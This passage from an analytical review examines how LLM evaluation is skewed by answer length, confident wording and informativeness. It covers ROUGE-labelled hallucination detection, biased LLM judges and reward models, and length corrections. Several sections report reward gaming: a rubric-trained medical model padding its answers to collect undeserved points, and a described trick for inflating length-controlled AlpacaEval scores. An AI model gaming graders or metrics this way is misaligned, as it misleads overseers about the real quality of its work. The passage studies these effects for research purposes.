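*Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (2021) explains that embedding models learn a word's vector from its contexts, so opposites such as "higher" and "lower", which occur in similar contexts, can get similar vectors.

### When ROUGE decides what counts as a hallucination

These mistakes also affect research on hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements by a model. A hallucination detector is meant to predict which answers are wrong without using a reference answer, usually from signs of model uncertainty. To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers are wrong, and many have used ROUGE to determine this.

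To test how much this matters, Janiak and colleagues had two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answer about 11,600 short factual questions from three collections. They labelled each answer as right or wrong twice, once with ROUGE and once with an LLM judge (GPT-4o mini) that saw the reference answer.

They also had three people check 200 of Mistral's answers. ROUGE and the judge each flagged 96 percent of the answers that people considered wrong. But people agreed that an answer was wrong in only 40 percent of the cases ROUGE flagged, compared with 74 percent for the judge. The team picked cases on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so ROUGE probably does better on ordinary answers. Still, on the full set of questions these answers came from, ROUGE rated 7.8 percent of Mistral's answers as correct, while the judge rated 39.0 percent as correct.

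The next table gives the AUROCs of several detectors under each set of labels, averaged over the three collections. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a random right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | Llama: ROUGE labels | Llama: judge labels | Mistral: ROUGE labels | Mistral: judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
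| Perplexity (how improbable the model finds its own words) | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy (how much repeated answers differ in meaning) | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Eigenscore (how much the model's internal states differ across repeated answers) | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Answer length | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

Among the established detectors, perplexity had the biggest drop, from 0.852 to 0.584 on one collection of Mistral's answers. Janiak and colleagues report this as 45.9 percent, which is relative to the lower number; relative to the starting value, it is 31 percent. Since guessing would score 0.5, the drop erased about three quarters of perplexity's apparent advantage over guessing.

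Perplexity and semantic entropy were exceptions to the drop on Llama's answers, where they did slightly better with the judge's labels. But with ROUGE labels, answer length was the best detector for both models, ahead of every more sophisticated method in the study.

Length easily affects these results, as repeating an answer shows. "It was published in 1813" scores 0.33 against "1813" and passes, but the same sentence written twice scores 0.18 and fails, although it is just as true. When Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, a detector's AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four, even though neither the detector nor the answers had improved.

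### How two length-dependent scores create false skill

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) explains why mistakes in the labels can favour some detectors over others. It studies uncertainty scores, which estimate how unsure a model is about its answer.

Random labelling mistakes do limited damage. Let $A$ be an uncertainty score's true AUROC, $p$ the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and $q$ the share labelled wrong that really are wrong. If the mistakes have nothing to do with the uncertainty score, their result simplifies to

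$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (A - 0.5)(p + q - 1)$$

With $p = q = 0.9$, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74, and 0.70 becomes 0.66. Both methods look worse than they are, but the better one still scores higher.

This protection disappears when the labels and the uncertainty score both depend on length. Imagine 100 short answers and 100 long ones, with half of each group correct. Length then doesn't help find errors, so its true AUROC is 0.5. Suppose ROUGE labels the short answers perfectly but marks every long answer as wrong, because the extra words push its score below the threshold.

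| | Labelled right | Labelled wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 50 | 50 |
| Long answers | 0 | 100 |

An answer's length can itself serve as an "uncertainty score." Every answer labelled right is short, while two thirds of those labelled wrong are long. If we draw one answer from each group, the one labelled wrong is longer two thirds of the time, and the two tie otherwise. Counting a tie as half a win gives a measured AUROC of 2/3 + 1/6 ≈ 0.83.

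Suppose a detector ignores length and has a true AUROC of 0.80. Every answer labelled right is actually right, so $p = 1$. Of the 150 labelled wrong, 100 are actually wrong, so $q = 0.67$. The detector's measured AUROC is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.67 = 0.70, which is lower than that of a score with no skill.

Some uncertainty scores depend on length because of how they are calculated. For example, the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 5-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a 30-token answer has 0.04. The longer answer looks much less certain, although the model was equally sure of every token.

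Santilli and colleagues tested for this effect with four models and four question sets. They also collected four human ratings for each of 450 answers.

| Way of labelling answers | Agreement with people (kappa) | Rank correlation with answer length |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.3 | 0.20 to 0.21 | −0.6 |
| BERTScore, threshold 0.8 | 0.13 to 0.16 | −0.7 |
| ROUGE-L recall, threshold 1 | 0.71 to 0.75 | 0.0 |
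| AlignScore (a small model trained to check whether texts agree) | 0.82 to 0.87 | −0.1 |
| LLM judge | 0.80 to 0.85 | 0.0 |

People agreed with each other at 0.83 to 0.86, and AlignScore and the LLM judge agreed with people about as well. BERTScore, which is supposed to capture meaning, depended on length as strongly as ROUGE did and agreed with people slightly less than ROUGE did. Janiak and colleagues also found that ROUGE matched their judge's labels better than BERTScore did.

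The low agreement for ROUGE-L F1 and BERTScore comes partly from the thresholds. ROUGE-L F1 had no agreement with people at a threshold of 0.5, which several earlier studies used. At that threshold, an answer can match a one-word reference only if it is three words or shorter, and these models answered in full sentences.

ROUGE-L recall does not penalize extra words, so it avoids the length problem, but a model can score well by listing several possible answers and including the right one.

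Bad labels can also affect detectors during training. Santilli and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict correctness from a model's internal state. Scores from the classifier trained on ROUGE labels had a correlation of −0.7 with answer length, while scores from the one trained on the judge's labels had a correlation of 0.0. The first classifier seems to have learned mostly to recognise long answers.

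Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words could have a similar effect to length, because they can both increase a model's uncertainty and reduce an answer's overlap with the reference.

### Does length really detect hallucinations?

Some of length's success as a detector is real. When Janiak and colleagues first gave the models five examples of short answers and used the judge's labels, the average length of several answers to the same question had an AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral. The best detectors, which require far more computation, scored 0.784 and 0.732, so length did nearly as well, at least for Mistral.

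Santilli and colleagues found the opposite, with length ranking last under the judge's labels. This is probably because they asked for one brief but complete sentence, so the answers varied less in length. Janiak and colleagues also asked for brevity, but their models often ignored the request, especially when they were wrong. In one of their tests, incorrect answers were on average more than twice as long as correct ones. When the researchers asked for long answers instead, correct and incorrect answers had almost the same average length, so length no longer helped tell them apart.

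Accuracy was also lower with the request for long answers, at 60 percent compared with 70 percent. Janiak and colleagues take this as evidence that length contributes to hallucination. But in a separate test, vaguer questions produced both longer answers and more errors, so the correlation between length and errors is partly due to the questions.

Longer answers also have more chances to contain a mistake. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), 27 percent of the shortest fifth of one model's answers contained a hallucination, compared with 85 percent of the longest fifth. The same increase would occur if every claim had an independent 10 percent chance of being false and the short answers had three claims each and the long ones eighteen. Length can therefore be good at identifying answers that contain an error even when every claim is equally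 reliable.

How well length predicts hallucinations also depends on the type of question. *HalluCXR* (2026) tested models on chest X-rays and found that length was a fairly good predictor overall (AUROC 0.782), but no better than guessing on narrow questions with short answers (0.449).

Newer models have the same problem. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) tests whether uncertainty scores can identify questions that are hard because of a problem with the image. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer length alone had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.67 for semantic entropy. A detector that scores well on such a test may only be measuring answer length.

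Researchers can check for this by comparing right and wrong answers of similar length. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) matched answers this way, and length alone then had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.53 in all eight combinations of model and question set. Any skill a detector shows on those answers must come from something other than length. Some detectors don't track length consistently. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, for example, found no consistent link between its uncertainty scores and length.

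### High similarity, little agreement

The same answers can also score high on embedding similarity and low on word overlap. Krishnappa and colleagues had four models answer 11,515 recent questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit and compared each answer with a summary of people's replies. For every model, the average cosine similarity was above 99 percent, while the average BLEU score for single words was below 8 percent. The researchers conclude that the models expressed the same meaning in different words.

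Their own data suggest instead that almost any answer scores this high, so 99 percent is weak evidence that the meaning is the same. An inference model classified only 3 to 9 percent of the answers as following from the summary, and 86 to 90 percent as neither following from it nor contradicting it. One question asked for the strangest unsolved mystery, and the summary mentioned the pyramids, the Bermuda Triangle and a missing TV remote. A model answered with the disappearance of Amelia Earhart, which the summary didn't mention, and still got 99.52 percent. On another question, a bare list of office words, such as "meeting" and "deadline", got 97.95 percent.

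The BERTScores in the study averaged 0.833 to 0.848, only slightly above the average of about 0.83 for random pairs of English sentences. That baseline is implied by an example on the software's download page, PyPI's *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, in which rescaling turns a raw score of 0.959 into 0.759. After the same rescaling, the four models would score only about 0.01 to 0.10. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Why this BERTScore has a high precision?*, a user reported a precision of 0.86 for two unrelated sentences, "who are you" and "look at the dogs".

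The low BLEU scores don't show that the answers were bad. Amelia Earhart is a good answer to the question. The prompt also limited answers to fewer than 50 words, which may have triggered BLEU's penalty for short answers.

Expert ratings are a better test. Nainia, Vignes-Lebbe and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond BLEU*, had a biodiversity expert rate 100 answers about plants from a French question-answering system. The correlations with the expert's accuracy ratings were 0.22 for BLEU, 0.29 for ROUGE-L and 0.32 for BERTScore. BERTScore correlated more strongly with relevance (0.42), which suggests that it is a better measure of whether an answer is on topic than of whether it is accurate.

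These correlations probably understate how useful the scores are. The average accuracy rating was 4.74 out of 5, so there were few bad answers to detect, and no second expert checked the ratings.

The paper's examples also show only one kind of failure, in which accurate answers get low scores. Nainia and colleagues warn that false answers can score well, but the expert gave all three of their examples full marks for accuracy. One example was a question about the colour of the hairs under a plant's leaflets, with the reference answer "The hairs are white." The system's answer gave the right colour, added that the hairs were dense and semi-erect, and received a BLEU score of 1.7 out of 100.

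### Where these scores work well

Overlap and similarity scores are much more useful when there are few good ways to word an answer. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (Xian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic scores with human ratings of answers from seven models. The table shows the range of rank correlations across the models.

| | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | GPT-4o judge with detailed criteria |
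|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions based on Wikipedia | 0.44 to 0.75 | 0.45 to 0.75 | 0.34 to 0.60 |
| Open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers | −0.14 to 0.29 | −0.10 to 0.26 | 0.55 to 0.84 |

On the factual questions, ROUGE-L scores matched human judgments more closely than the judge's scores did for all seven models. There were only 50 questions, so this advantage may not hold elsewhere, but ROUGE-L was clearly a reasonable choice for the factual questions and nearly useless for the open-ended ones.

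Even a simple check can work well. On a third set of questions, Xian and colleagues tested whether each long answer contained the expected short answers word for word. For five of the seven models, this check matched the human ratings better than a GPT-4o judge with a basic prompt. With more detailed criteria, the judge did better for six of the seven.

ROUGE-L and BERTScore both fell as answers got longer. Xian and colleagues write in their introduction that LLM judges had no significant length bias, but in their detailed results, judges gave longer answers higher scores, or at least fewer low ones. Replacing ROUGE with a judge may therefore reward length instead of penalizing it.

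In machine translation, where the source text limits what a good answer can say, Zhang and colleagues found that BERTScore agreed with human judgments better than BLEU and other existing scores did. An evaluator can also make answers more uniform by showing the model examples. After Janiak and colleagues showed two models five short examples, ROUGE agreed with the judge more closely for both.

Overlap scores are also cheap, and they give the same result every time. A developer can run ROUGE on thousands of answers after every change to a model, and a sudden drop is a good reason to read some of them. Judges cost more and can be less stable. When Xian and colleagues changed the temperature of a GPT-4o judge, which controls randomness, its ranking of GPT-4o among ten models moved from fourth to sixth at one setting and to second at another. However, the models' scores were close together on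 those questions, and on another set the ranking didn't change.

### What separates similarity from correctness

An answer can closely match its reference and still be wrong if the few words that differ are important. If a 100-word answer copies its reference but gives a dose of 50 mg instead of 5 mg, 99 of the 100 words match and its ROUGE-L F1 is 0.99. The same mistake in a ten-word answer would lower the score to 0.90, so a single dangerous error affects the score less as answers get longer.

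A small model may be enough to check whether a reference supports or contradicts an answer. AlignScore uses RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, and BERTScore normally uses a version of the same model for English. Yet in the study by Santilli and colleagues, AlignScore agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with one another, while BERTScore did little better than chance. The choice of threshold may explain part of that gap, but AlignScore's developers also trained it on tasks such as checking facts and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, while BERTScore only measures how closely an answer resembles the reference.

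## Do people and AI judges reward length and polish?

Researchers test overlap and similarity scores by comparing them with the verdicts of people or LLM judges. That only works if the form of an answer doesn't sway those verdicts. A judge that rates the longer of two equally correct answers higher has a length bias. People may have the same bias, or a similar one towards fluent, confident or friendly wording.

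### Fluent mistakes

Radboud University's research web page *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* describes a 2026 experiment that varied a chatbot's style and the accuracy of its answers. Users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave wrong information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers.

This doesn't prove that users failed to notice the errors. Two very different sets of ratings (both invented) would produce the same tie:

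| Chatbot | Users who respond to style and accuracy | Users who respond to neither |
|---|---|---|
| Curt, wrong | 4 | 6 |
| Curt, right | 6 | 6 |
| Eloquent, wrong | 6 | 6 |
| Eloquent, right | 8 | 6 |

In the first column, eloquence and accuracy each add two points, so an eloquent wrong answer scores the same as a curt correct one. In the second column, neither changes the score. If the two effects in the first column are additive, the tie means that users gave accuracy no more weight than style, which is worrying for anyone who uses such ratings to measure answer quality.

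*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, who study how people use media. Liao and Sundar told 477 participants they were trying out a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one prompt from a prepared list and got an answer in a more or a less conversational style. All the answers were false, including one that claimed ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Participants found the more conversational answers more credible.

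Because every answer was false, the experiment can't show whether a chatty style makes people worse at spotting errors or just raises their trust in all answers, including true ones. The second effect would do little harm with a chatbot that is nearly always right.

Some people also had a way to check the answer. A small warning icon did not lower their trust. Trust fell only among those who clicked a button to verify the information, and nearly half clicked it when they had the choice. Those who chose to click may have been more sceptical to begin with.

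In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave participants a difficult quiz and found that a polite chatbot made them less susceptible to its false answers. This doesn't contradict the experiment on chattiness, since politeness differs from chattiness, but it does suggest that "polish" covers too many qualities to have a single effect.

### Confident wording

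Researchers were already questioning ratings by ordinary users in 2023, when developers were starting to rely on them for testing and training. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of paid online workers rate the overall quality of 900 texts, mostly written by language models, and a second group check the same texts for ten kinds of error. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusals to answer lowered it the most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

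As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed workers an answer under the wrong question. Workers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, although their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the question. A bad overall impression seems to have lowered their factuality ratings.

In the second experiment, the models had hidden instructions to write in a cautious or an authoritative tone, or in simple or complex language. The workers again checked the answers for errors. The authors also checked 300 answers themselves, because a change of tone might change the real number of errors.

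The workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in authoritative answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers with no special tone, while the authors found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

The results for complex language were different. The authors found fewer factual errors in the complex answers, but the workers' error counts hardly changed. In this experiment, complexity was a sign of accuracy that the workers didn't use when looking for errors. However, their overall quality ratings correlated with complexity (0.53) and more strongly with confident wording (0.68).

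These correlations can't show whether confident wording raised the ratings or good answers sounded more confident. The comparison of error counts is better evidence because it uses a separate estimate of the truth. However, that estimate came from the authors, who knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their ratings were not strictly unbiased. The models were also weak by current standards. Mistakes are now rarer and subtler, which probably makes it more tempting for workers to rely on tone.

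### Longer answers rank higher

An answer's length can affect how LLM judges rate it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions that US doctors had asked during their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to a question from best to worst. The answers were shown in random order, without the names of the models that wrote them.

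An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, a large difference in a list of eight. The average ranks of the models that came second to sixth overall spanned only 1.25 places, from 3.37 to 4.62. If length itself caused the improvement, doubling the length of its answers could move a model from sixth place to about second.

The researchers ran a similar test on 200 simulated consultations, in which each model played the doctor and another model played the patient. Doubling the length was associated with an improvement of 1.66 places after two turns of conversation and 3.00 places after six.

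The analysis compares answers to the same question from the same judge, so a mix of easy and hard questions can't explain the result. It also controls for which model wrote each answer, so the result isn't just due to better models writing more.

But a model may write more on a particular question because it knows more about it. The medical judges also scored each answer on completeness and clinical usefulness, and an extra paragraph on side effects can improve both. They had general criteria but no description of what a good answer to each question should contain. In Lin's exam study, where the judges had a rubric, the wordier model got almost the same marks as the other. Ansari and colleagues published before doctors had finished reviewing the medical answers without knowing which model wrote each one, so nobody has shown whether the longer answers were better.

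### One correct solution at two lengths

School maths makes it easier to separate length from quality, because a solution can become much longer while staying correct. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used this to test five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. Reward models are trained to predict which answers people prefer, and developers use their scores to train chatbots, which can pick up the reward models' biases.

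For each problem, the researchers collected three answers:

| Answer | Average length |
|---|---|
| Incorrect | 184 words |
| Correct, concise | 171 words |
| Correct, verbose | 477 words |

A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the concise correct answer and the incorrect one in repeated attempts at the problem, then expanded the correct answer into a verbose version. The researchers counted how often each reward model scored the concise correct answer above the incorrect one, and how often it scored the verbose version above the same incorrect answer. If length has no influence, the two rates should be equal.

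All five reward models differed in accuracy depending on whether the correct answer was concise or verbose. The oldest, based on the DeBERTa model, did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but usually chose correctly when it was verbose. It could identify the longer text without being able to recognise correct maths. A developer who tested it only with long correct answers and short wrong ones would have concluded that it was good at checking solutions.

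Several newer reward models had the opposite bias and were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was verbose. Their developers had selected the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. That is plausible, but they didn't compare versions of one model trained with and without such data.

The expanded solutions could also be worse in ways other than length. A small model that stretches 171 words to 477 may repeat itself or add a confusing step, and a reward model could reasonably score the solution lower for that. It should still score a tedious correct solution above a wrong one, though, so the newer models' mistakes count as errors whether length or these other flaws caused them.

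Fein and colleagues also tested confident wording by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers and changing nothing else. When both versions were wrong, every reward model usually preferred the one without the phrase, although the warning would help a reader. Adding the phrase to a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6 percent. The version without the phrase was seven words shorter, so this preference for confidence is separate from a preference for length.

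The workers in the 2023 experiment showed much the same preference for confidence. Reward models may have learned the preference from their training data, which consists of comparisons made by people or other models, but the test doesn't identify its source.

### Detail that contradicts the picture

A judge may also favour an answer because it contains more detail. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, studied judges that compare two answers to a question about an image. In one example, the question asks for a park's name, which isn't visible in the photo. One answer says so. The other gives a name and claims it is carved on a bench. The judge chose the answer with the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, correctly said that the name couldn't be determined.

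To find out how common this is, the researchers took pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one and had GPT-4o decide, without seeing the image, which was more informative. People had preferred the less informative answer in 32 percent of the pairs. The researchers compared each judge's accuracy on these pairs with its accuracy on the rest.

| Judge | Accuracy when people preferred the more informative answer | Accuracy when they preferred the less informative one | Gap | Gap after making lengths equal |
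|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 85% | about 26% | 59.0 points | 44.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 80% | about 39% | 40.6 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | about 82% | about 29% | 52.9 | 40.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | about 78% | about 18% | 60.2 | 36.7 |

The first two columns are calculations from the published gaps, the judges' overall accuracy and the 32 percent share.

On pairs in which the less informative answer was better, all four judges were right much less than half the time, so they were systematically choosing the answer that people had rejected. This indicates a bias and not just that these pairs are harder to judge, because a judge that couldn't tell the answers apart would be right half the time by guessing.

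Making the two answers equally long reduced the gap by 17 to 39 percent, so an evaluator who corrects only for length would miss most of this bias. Zou and colleagues call informativeness the root cause of length bias. Their result fits that idea, but it would also fit if judges had separate preferences for length and informativeness that usually favored the same answer.

The judges hardly used the images. Without the image, GPT-4o's accuracy on these pairs fell only from 66.5 to 65.5 percent. The bias could be smaller in a text-only judge that checks facts from its own knowledge, because it can't make the mistake of ignoring an image.

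The instructions may also have contributed, because they listed helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail as criteria alongside accuracy. A judge that follows them literally has several reasons to choose the answer with the invented park name and only one to reject it. People received the same instructions, however, and chose the honest answer. The study also treats every human choice as correct, although some people may have preferred the less informative answer because it was easier to read.

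### What a rubric pays for

Training on a score can magnify even a small preference for longer answers. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a medical model on rubric scores, and its answers almost tripled in length. Most of the rubric points were for containing something (presence), and few for avoiding something (absence). The table shows how often the model's answers met each kind of criterion before and after training.

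| Kind of criterion | Example | Share of points | Met before | Met after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of facts | Lists at least three symptoms | 70.6% | 24.1% | 38.5% |
| Presence of safety advice | Tells the user to consult a healthcare provider | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Presence of good style | Uses clear language without jargon | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Absence of errors | Contains no medically incorrect statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
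| Absence of unwanted content | Doesn't invent eligibility rules | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

The imbalance is hard to avoid because a doctor can list ten facts that belong in a good answer about anaemia, but can't list every false or irrelevant statement a model might make. A general criterion such as "no incorrect statements" covers them all, but it is worth few points here, and a grader has to check the whole answer to apply it.

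Safety advice improved most, probably because it is the easiest to add. A sentence telling the user to see a doctor fits almost any medical answer and requires no knowledge of the illness. But when three stronger models judged the answers without the rubric, the average safety rating fell slightly, from 5.76 to 5.61 out of 7.

When the researchers compared answers to the same question at different stages of training, longer answers tended to meet more of the presence criteria (correlation 0.53). Length was unrelated to how many of the absence criteria they met. These results are consistent with the rubric having encouraged longer answers, but Mahmoud and colleagues point out that they don't prove it. A direct test would train the same model on a rubric with more points for avoiding errors and see whether its answers stayed shorter.

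The rating for factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00, but this doesn't necessarily mean the model became less reliable, because the scale counts errors per answer and the answers had become almost three times as long. A 5 means one or two incorrect claims and a 3 means three or four, so the drop corresponds to roughly one more wrong claim per answer.

The judges' overall preference for the original model also needs careful interpretation, because their instructions told them to mark down padding and to score an answer with many items and several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate one. With the rubric, the same models had preferred the long answers, so they didn't consistently favor one length, and their instructions had a large influence on which answer won.

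Answers also grew more when the grader used in training was weaker. Medical answers grew to about four times their original length with the weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, and to 2.8 times with the stronger one. For science answers, the figures were 2.4 and 1.6 times. The weaker grader often gave points that the answer hadn't earned. Across both graders, about a third of the undeserved points were for criteria that required two things when the answer contained only one. Another fifth were for answers that were merely on the right topic. A long answer touches on more topics, so a lenient grader will probably give it more points.

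By the end of the medical training with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, all three stronger models rejected 65 percent of the model's newly earned points, up from 39 percent early on. With the stronger grader, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 percent. The exact growth in length may be partly due to chance, but the difference between graders was in the same direction in both subjects.

The researchers also tested the trained medical model on HealthBench, a set of health questions with its own rubrics. Its answers were 1.7 times as long as the original model's, and their rating for factual correctness fell by only 0.42. Mahmoud and colleagues say the weaker effects on HealthBench are consistent with its rubrics, in which 22.5 percent of the points are for leaving something out. But the rubrics can't explain the smaller drop in factual correctness, because the model never trained on them and the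 judges who rated correctness didn't use them. The questions are a more likely reason.

### When the longer answer deserves to win

People may prefer longer answers because those answers are better. A patient who asks about a new drug may well want to know about its side effects, so a judge is right to reward an answer for covering them. To measure a bias toward length itself, researchers need to find out how much of the preference remains after accounting for useful content.

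The correlation between length and score can be misleading even about the direction of a bias. Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer reward models, was among those that gave lower scores to verbose maths solutions. Yet when Fein and colleagues used it to score a broad collection of ordinary answers, longer answers got higher scores (correlation 0.27), most likely because they were often better. Someone who saw only the correlation would think the model favoured length, and a correction based on it could make the model's real bias worse. Statistical corrections for length face this problem in general, because they require an estimate of how much of the effect comes from longer answers being better.

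Ansari and colleagues tested whether models favour their own work by having several judges rank the same answers, so that differences in answer quality couldn't affect the comparison. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The figure was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for the smallest model. Revealing the models' names reduced the effect slightly, so judges seem to respond to something in the writing, such as a familiar style or a preferred kind of evidence. However, because this method only measures differences between judges, it can't detect a bias they all share, such as all eight overvaluing length by the same amount.

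Ansari and colleagues describe a much cruder earlier experiment, in which researchers paired long medical answers with unrelated questions. Some LLM judges still gave the answers high scores. Detail that has nothing to do with the question can't justify a high score, so this is strong evidence of a bias in those judges. It doesn't show how large the bias is when both answers are on topic.

The maths test is more precise because it changes the answer's length while keeping it correct. This is hard to do with an open question. If a model expands a 100-word answer about a drug to 300 words, it will either repeat itself or add claims that may be true, false or irrelevant. Researchers then have to check those claims separately, as Hosking and colleagues did. An experiment could compare four answers to each question: short and correct, long and correct, short with an error, and long with the same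 error. If a judge prefers the long answer with the error to the short correct one, and the added text contains nothing the user needs, length has outweighed correctness.

The doctors' review of the medical answers could help show whether the judges' preference for longer answers was deserved. If doctors who check the facts also rank an answer about 1.3 places higher when it is twice as long, the preference was mostly deserved. If they rank long and short answers about equally, the preference was mostly length bias. Doctors can be swayed by confident wording too, so it would help if they checked individual claims before ranking whole answers.

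## Can the effect of length be removed from a score?

Checking whether a long answer deserved its high score takes an expert and a lot of time, so evaluators who compare dozens of models usually apply a statistical correction instead. They estimate how much length adds to a score and subtract that amount.

### Comparing models as if their answers were equally long

AlpacaEval is an automatic test of chatbots. A model answers 805 instructions, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. The score is the win rate, the judge's average probability of preferring the tested model's answer. Because the judge favoured long answers, a developer could raise the score by telling a model to give more detail. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) proposes estimating what the win rate would be if both models'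 answers had the same length.

The first step is to fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. It predicts the probability that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on instruction $x$:

$$P = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi\,\tanh(d/s)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

The function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into a probability. The $\theta$ terms are the models' general strengths. In the length term, $d$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of such differences, and $\phi$ is how strongly length affects this model's chances. The tanh function levels off, so making a long answer even longer has little further effect. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others.

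The second step is to set $d$ to zero, recalculate the probability for every instruction, and average the results.

Suppose a model's strength is 0.4 below the baseline's, $\phi$ is 1, and its answers are one standard deviation longer. If we ignore the instruction term, length adds 0.76, so the sum is 0.36 and the predicted win rate is 59 percent. Setting the length term to zero removes the advantage from longer answers, so the sum is −0.4 and the predicted win rate is 40 percent.

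Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible.

| Model | Win rate, concise | Win rate, detailed | Corrected, concise | Corrected, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |

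Without the correction, GPT-4 Turbo prompted to be concise scored below the three weaker models prompted to give detail. The correction kept GPT-4 Turbo ahead of all three regardless of the prompt.

The correction worked best for Mixtral, whose corrected win rate hardly depended on the prompt. It had much less effect on the older GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, whose corrected win rates still rose by 12 points between the concise and detailed prompts, compared with 14 and 15 points without it. As a result, Mixtral came second of the four when all were concise and last when all were detailed. Some of these changes may be legitimate, because a model told to be concise may leave out something useful, and a good correction shouldn't remove that difference in quality from the score.

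Dubois and colleagues also compared the rankings with those of Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). A closer match with Arena doesn't show that the corrected score is free of length bias, since Arena's voters also like long answers. The match may have improved only because the GPT-4 judge favored long answers more than people did.

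The correction also created a new way to cheat. A developer could cut most of a model's answers to a few characters and leave only its best ones at normal length. Because the shortened answers lose and the others tend to win, the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the ordinary win rate was 3.7 percent and the corrected one was 25.9 percent. They then added a penalty on large values of $\phi$, so that the fit attributes poor results to the model's weakness before length. That lowered the corrected rate to 12.2 percent, still more than three times the ordinary rate.

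Two simpler corrections also had problems. One averages the win rate on instructions where the model wrote more than the baseline with the win rate where it wrote less. The same trick raised that score by 41 points. The other divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference. The trick affected this score less, but two models' scores against each other need not add up to 100, as win rates do.

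### Adding terms for style

Chatbot Arena's operators adopted a similar correction in 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* explains that the site ranked GPT-4o mini higher and Claude lower than anecdotal experience suggested.

Arena uses a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each LLM a strength $\beta$, so that A beats B with probability $\sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B)$. Style control adds a term for each of four surface measures: tokens, headers, bold phrases and lists.

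$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k \propto \frac{f_k(A)-f_k(B)}{f_k(A)+f_k(B)}$$

Here $f_k(A)$ is the count of feature $k$ in A's answer. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so a gap of 20 tokens is larger between short answers (0.33 for 20 against 40) than between long ones (0.02 for 500 against 520). The new ranking uses only the $\beta$ values, so it compares the models as if their answers had the same style.

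| Terms included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | | | |

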